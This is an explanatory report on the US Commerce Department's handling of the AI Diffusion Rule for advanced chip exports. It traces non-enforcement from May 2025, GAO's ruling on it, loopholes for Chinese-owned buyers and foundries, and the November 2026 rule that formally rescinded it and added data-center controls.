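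## From non-enforcement to formal rescission, May 2025 to November 2026

To remove a rule from the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of rules in force, an agency has to publish another rule in the Federal Register. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its plan to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule in a May 2025 press release but did not publish a rule repealing it, so the regulation remained law even though BIS had promised not to enforce it. More than a year later, the law firm Miller & Chevalier noted in *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) that BIS had still not formally rescinded the rule.

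Legal procedure does not explain the delay. Most agencies must propose a change and take comments before making it, but BIS can usually skip that step for export controls. It did so when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule and again when it removed the rule. The formal rescission came 17 months after Tim Mooney of BIS said a rescission document was already under review.

The administration probably had not decided what would replace the rule. In the spring 2025 edition of the government's agenda of planned regulations, BIS wrote that it intended to rescind "portions" of the rule and issue a "more streamlined framework", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The press release had announced a broader rescission. On February 26, 2026, BIS sent a draft to the White House office that reviews regulations before publication. The draft was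 retitled "AI Action Plan Implementation" but was part of the same rulemaking, so it probably combined a partial rescission with the new framework. Neither the title nor the agenda entry shows which exports would have needed a license. BIS withdrew the draft in March without publishing it.

### The Government Accountability Office's decision

On November 19, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the announced rescission was a rule under the Congressional Review Act (CRA). Under that law, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject it. Commerce explained its position in a letter dated January 30, 2026, and GAO issued its decision on May 12.

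GAO treated the planned rescission and the non-enforcement instruction in the press release as two separate actions. Commerce said it had only begun the process of rescinding the rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO agreed that a planned rescission was not yet a final action and did not consider it further. The non-enforcement instruction was different because BIS was already following it.

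The CRA uses the definition of a rule in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make regulations. In short, a rule is an agency statement with future effect that carries out, interprets or lays down law or policy. GAO found that the instruction met this definition because it came from Commerce, covered every company subject to the AI Diffusion Rule, and set out how BIS would act from then on.

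Commerce argued that the instruction was not final either. It cited a federal appeals court's test from *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2018), under which an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO answered that this test determines when someone can sue an agency and has no bearing on what Congress may review. GAO still considered whether the instruction was preliminary, and compared it with a federal standards agency's draft guidance, which GAO had held in 2024 was not a rule. The standards agency had asked for comments and planned to revise its draft, while Commerce had not asked for comments and could not identify any process in which the instruction might change.

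Commerce also argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. The CRA exempts rules about an agency's own procedures if they do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. Commerce cited two earlier policies that GAO had found exempt: the Justice Department's "zero-tolerance" policy on prosecuting illegal border crossings, and the end of a program that returned migrants to Mexico while their cases were pending. GAO replied that immigration law still determined the migrants' rights in both cases. It saw a closer match in its January 2026 decision that a press statement by the credit union regulator was a rule. That statement had told some credit unions that they no longer had to report their income from overdraft fees. Kessler's instruction likewise lifted duties from outsiders, including licensing, reporting and checks on customers.

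In its letter, Commerce had written that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". This supported the policy but hurt Commerce's position in the dispute, because the exemption covers only rules without a substantial effect on outsiders. GAO quoted the sentence as confirmation that Commerce was doing more than managing its staff. Commerce's original reasons created the same problem, since the heavier the burden it said it was lifting, the less the instruction looked like an internal matter.

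GAO's distinction is imperfect. In 2024 it had exempted an Education Department policy of not penalizing student-loan borrowers for missed payments, because they still owed the money. Exporters, too, still had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, which GAO wrote "remains in effect". But the student-loan policy lasted twelve months, with interest accruing and penalties to resume afterwards. Commerce had set no end date and meant to repeal the rule, so no exporter had reason to expect enforcement later.

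GAO could not make BIS submit the instruction to Congress, let alone enforce the rule. Its opinions on the CRA matter mostly in the Senate, which has treated them as starting the period for a disapproval vote. A disapproval also needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto, and President Trump was unlikely to sign a rebuke of his own Commerce Department. Congress does not appear to have acted. Letters that Warren and the Republican chairman of the House China committee sent to BIS that summer mention no resolution, and BIS wrote in November that it had never enforced the rule. Even a successful resolution would only have canceled the instruction, and BIS could still have chosen not to bring any cases.

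For companies, little changed. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that they were left to make "risk-based decisions for compliance".

### Sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China

The AI Diffusion Rule had also rewritten older license requirements, and ignoring the whole rule left it unclear whether those still applied. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) gives the history of the most important one:

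- **November 17, 2023:** BIS begins requiring a license to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, wherever the buyer itself is.
- **January 2025:** for the more powerful class of these chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moves this requirement to another section of the regulations and merges it into the new worldwide license requirement.
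- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

Suppose the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company ordered 1,000 of Nvidia's best processors in late 2025. The license requirement that used to cover such a sale had been absorbed into another, which BIS had promised not to enforce. An exporter could conclude that the sale needed no license in practice, although the text of the regulations still required one.

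BIS addressed the question on May 31, 2026, more than a year after creating it. It said it was still enforcing the requirement because the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule. Non-enforcement applied only to buyers without a parent company in China or another embargoed country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig accepted this reading in *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* and described the requirement as "fully in force" since 2023.

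This is a reasonable account of what BIS had wanted all along, but it fits poorly with what BIS had announced. The press release made no such exception, and 19 days earlier GAO had described the policy as covering everybody. The paragraph that BIS cited as its authority also contained the worldwide requirement. BIS was therefore enforcing the same paragraph against some buyers and ignoring it for others, and exporters could not have learned from the text which buyers were affected.

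Officials also disputed whether there had ever been a loophole, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. The article said the loophole lasted 18 months, but the two BIS announcements were a little over 12 months apart. Bloomberg reported on June 4 that some in the administration worried that Chinese firms had used the loophole to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

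Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips sold this way. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* called the number unclear. The only estimate comes from an unnamed source who told the South China Morning Post it was probably in the hundreds of thousands. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* applies this figure to chips in the headline but to servers in the text. The difference is large because one server often holds eight chips. If the source meant chips, even 200,000 would equal the most that Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. A leak of that size would be serious, but a single anonymous estimate is weak evidence that it happened.

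BIS let data centers that were otherwise following the rules keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice", and did not try to recover any. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, criticized this and pointed out that BIS had announced no new means of enforcement (FDD, 2026). It also noted that the guidance did not cover the companies that manufacture the chips.

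### The chip factories' duties

In 2023 and 2024, TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes chips other companies design, produced about $500 million worth of chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm. Sophgo passed them on to Huawei for its Ascend processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which it issued a day after publishing the AI Diffusion Rule. The foundry rule requires foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip they make is a restricted AI chip, unless they can show otherwise in one of several approved ways.

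The presumption matters only if restricted chips need a license for their destination, and the AI Diffusion Rule created the worldwide license requirement. If BIS was not enforcing that requirement, TSMC could presume that a chip for an unknown designer in Singapore was restricted and still ship it without a license. The May 31 guidance did not help much, because it covered buyers with Chinese parent companies, which front companies are set up to hide.

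BIS did not settle this when it published Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements (2026) on June 17. The document answers only whether the guidance also covers servers and other products containing the chips. Its original file name began with "fdd", the usual abbreviation for the foundry rule, and BIS later changed it. Politico reported the following week that Commerce had dropped tighter guidance for chipmakers.

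Warren listed these events in a July 17 letter to Kessler (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She wrote that BIS had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the license requirement it depended on. Kessler had testified three days earlier that supplying a Chinese front company would be a violation, but had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement on foundries. Warren asked for six sets of documents by August 7. The most revealing would be any in which BIS had told companies whether they needed licenses, because these letters would show how it had read its own policy before the matter became public.

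John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), raised the same problem with Kessler on August 6. He supported the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and called the result an "ambiguity", whereas Warren saw an open loophole. To his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the foundry rule, so the danger was that one of them would stop, or would use the confusion as a defense. He suggested that BIS either issue another clarification or formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate license requirement for foundries. Under the second option, BIS would finish what it had announced in May 2025 in order to make the remaining controls enforceable.

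### The rule of November 19, 2026

The formal rescission came during a political crisis over chip exports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just stepped down after reports about his ties to an associate at the Chinese company Megaspeed. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) said reports also linked the associate to $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. *Political fallout widens in Nvidia spy scandal* (AFP, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly rebuked the Commerce Department and that Lutnick had agreed to testify before the Senate about the department's handling of export controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the new regulation the first policy response to the scandal.

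The Bureau of Industry and Security released the 132-page text with a press release dated November 15, and it took effect on publication four days later. In the release, the bureau described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The release did not mention the AI Diffusion Rule.

In the summary of its regulation *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it was formalizing "the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule", which it had announced in May 2025. It did not repeat the three reasons it had given then. It also wrote that the rule "has never been enforced". That is true only if one accepts the bureau's reasoning of May 31, because BIS had been requiring licenses under a paragraph that came from the AI Diffusion Rule.

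Despite the summary's wording, BIS did not remove the whole rule. According to Morrison Foerster, most of it is gone but two important parts remain, so the word "portions" in the 2025 agenda proved accurate.

| | Under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| Removed | The worldwide license requirement, and with it the limits on second-tier countries; several license exceptions; the control on model weights |
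| Kept | The license exception for chipmakers and server assemblers; the worldwide reach of the direct-product provision for advanced chips |
| Restored | The earlier license requirements for China and other listed countries, such as Saudi Arabia |
| Added | A license requirement for five more countries; a license requirement for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies; tighter conditions for foundries |

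The five countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS said present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports.

A Malaysian cloud company now needs a license to buy 1,000 H100s, which it could have bought without one under the AI Diffusion Rule. An American company can equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, and it is not subject to the old rule's cap of 7% of its computing power in any one country like Malaysia. This is close to the condition Lutnick set in June 2025, that American companies run the data centers.

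The new control on data centers closes a gap that was much older than the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS advised in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not buy. Now a seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 758 H100s) to companies with headquarters or parents in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. The control applies wherever the data center is located, although Johnson describes it as covering data centers in the embargoed countries.

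Operators have to count linked sites together, and they need a license themselves if they take on such customers after the chips arrive. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The requirement does not cover recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so operators may also face a dispute over those rentals.

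BIS gave foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a chip's designer is in a country subject to a license requirement. Those countries now include Singapore and Malaysia, the two Warren had named as possible routes for diversion.

BIS also warned governments that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The Biden administration had offered higher limits to countries that gave security assurances. The new rule's summary mentions no comparable reward and does not define "tolerate evasion."

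Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a sign that America was "serious" about such loopholes.

### How far it is the simpler replacement

For most chip buyers, the November rule is simpler than the one it replaced. A Polish or Indian company without a Chinese parent no longer faces a national quota or has to file a certificate under the AI Diffusion Rule. Governments in the middle of that rule's three groups no longer have to wonder how to move up, though five of them now have a more pointed complaint.

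Cloud companies get less relief. They have to find out who ultimately owns each customer, measure how much computing power those customers use across connected sites, and keep checking for as long as they have the chips. These duties apply to any operator with enough customers from the listed countries, whereas many of the old rule's duties fell on operators that chose to seek validated status. A company can violate the new duties without moving any chips.

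As a replacement, the rule is also narrower than the "bold, inclusive strategy" that Kessler promised in May 2025. BIS listed no new control on model weights to replace the one it deleted, and no general terms on which trusted countries could expect to get chips. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule became binding.
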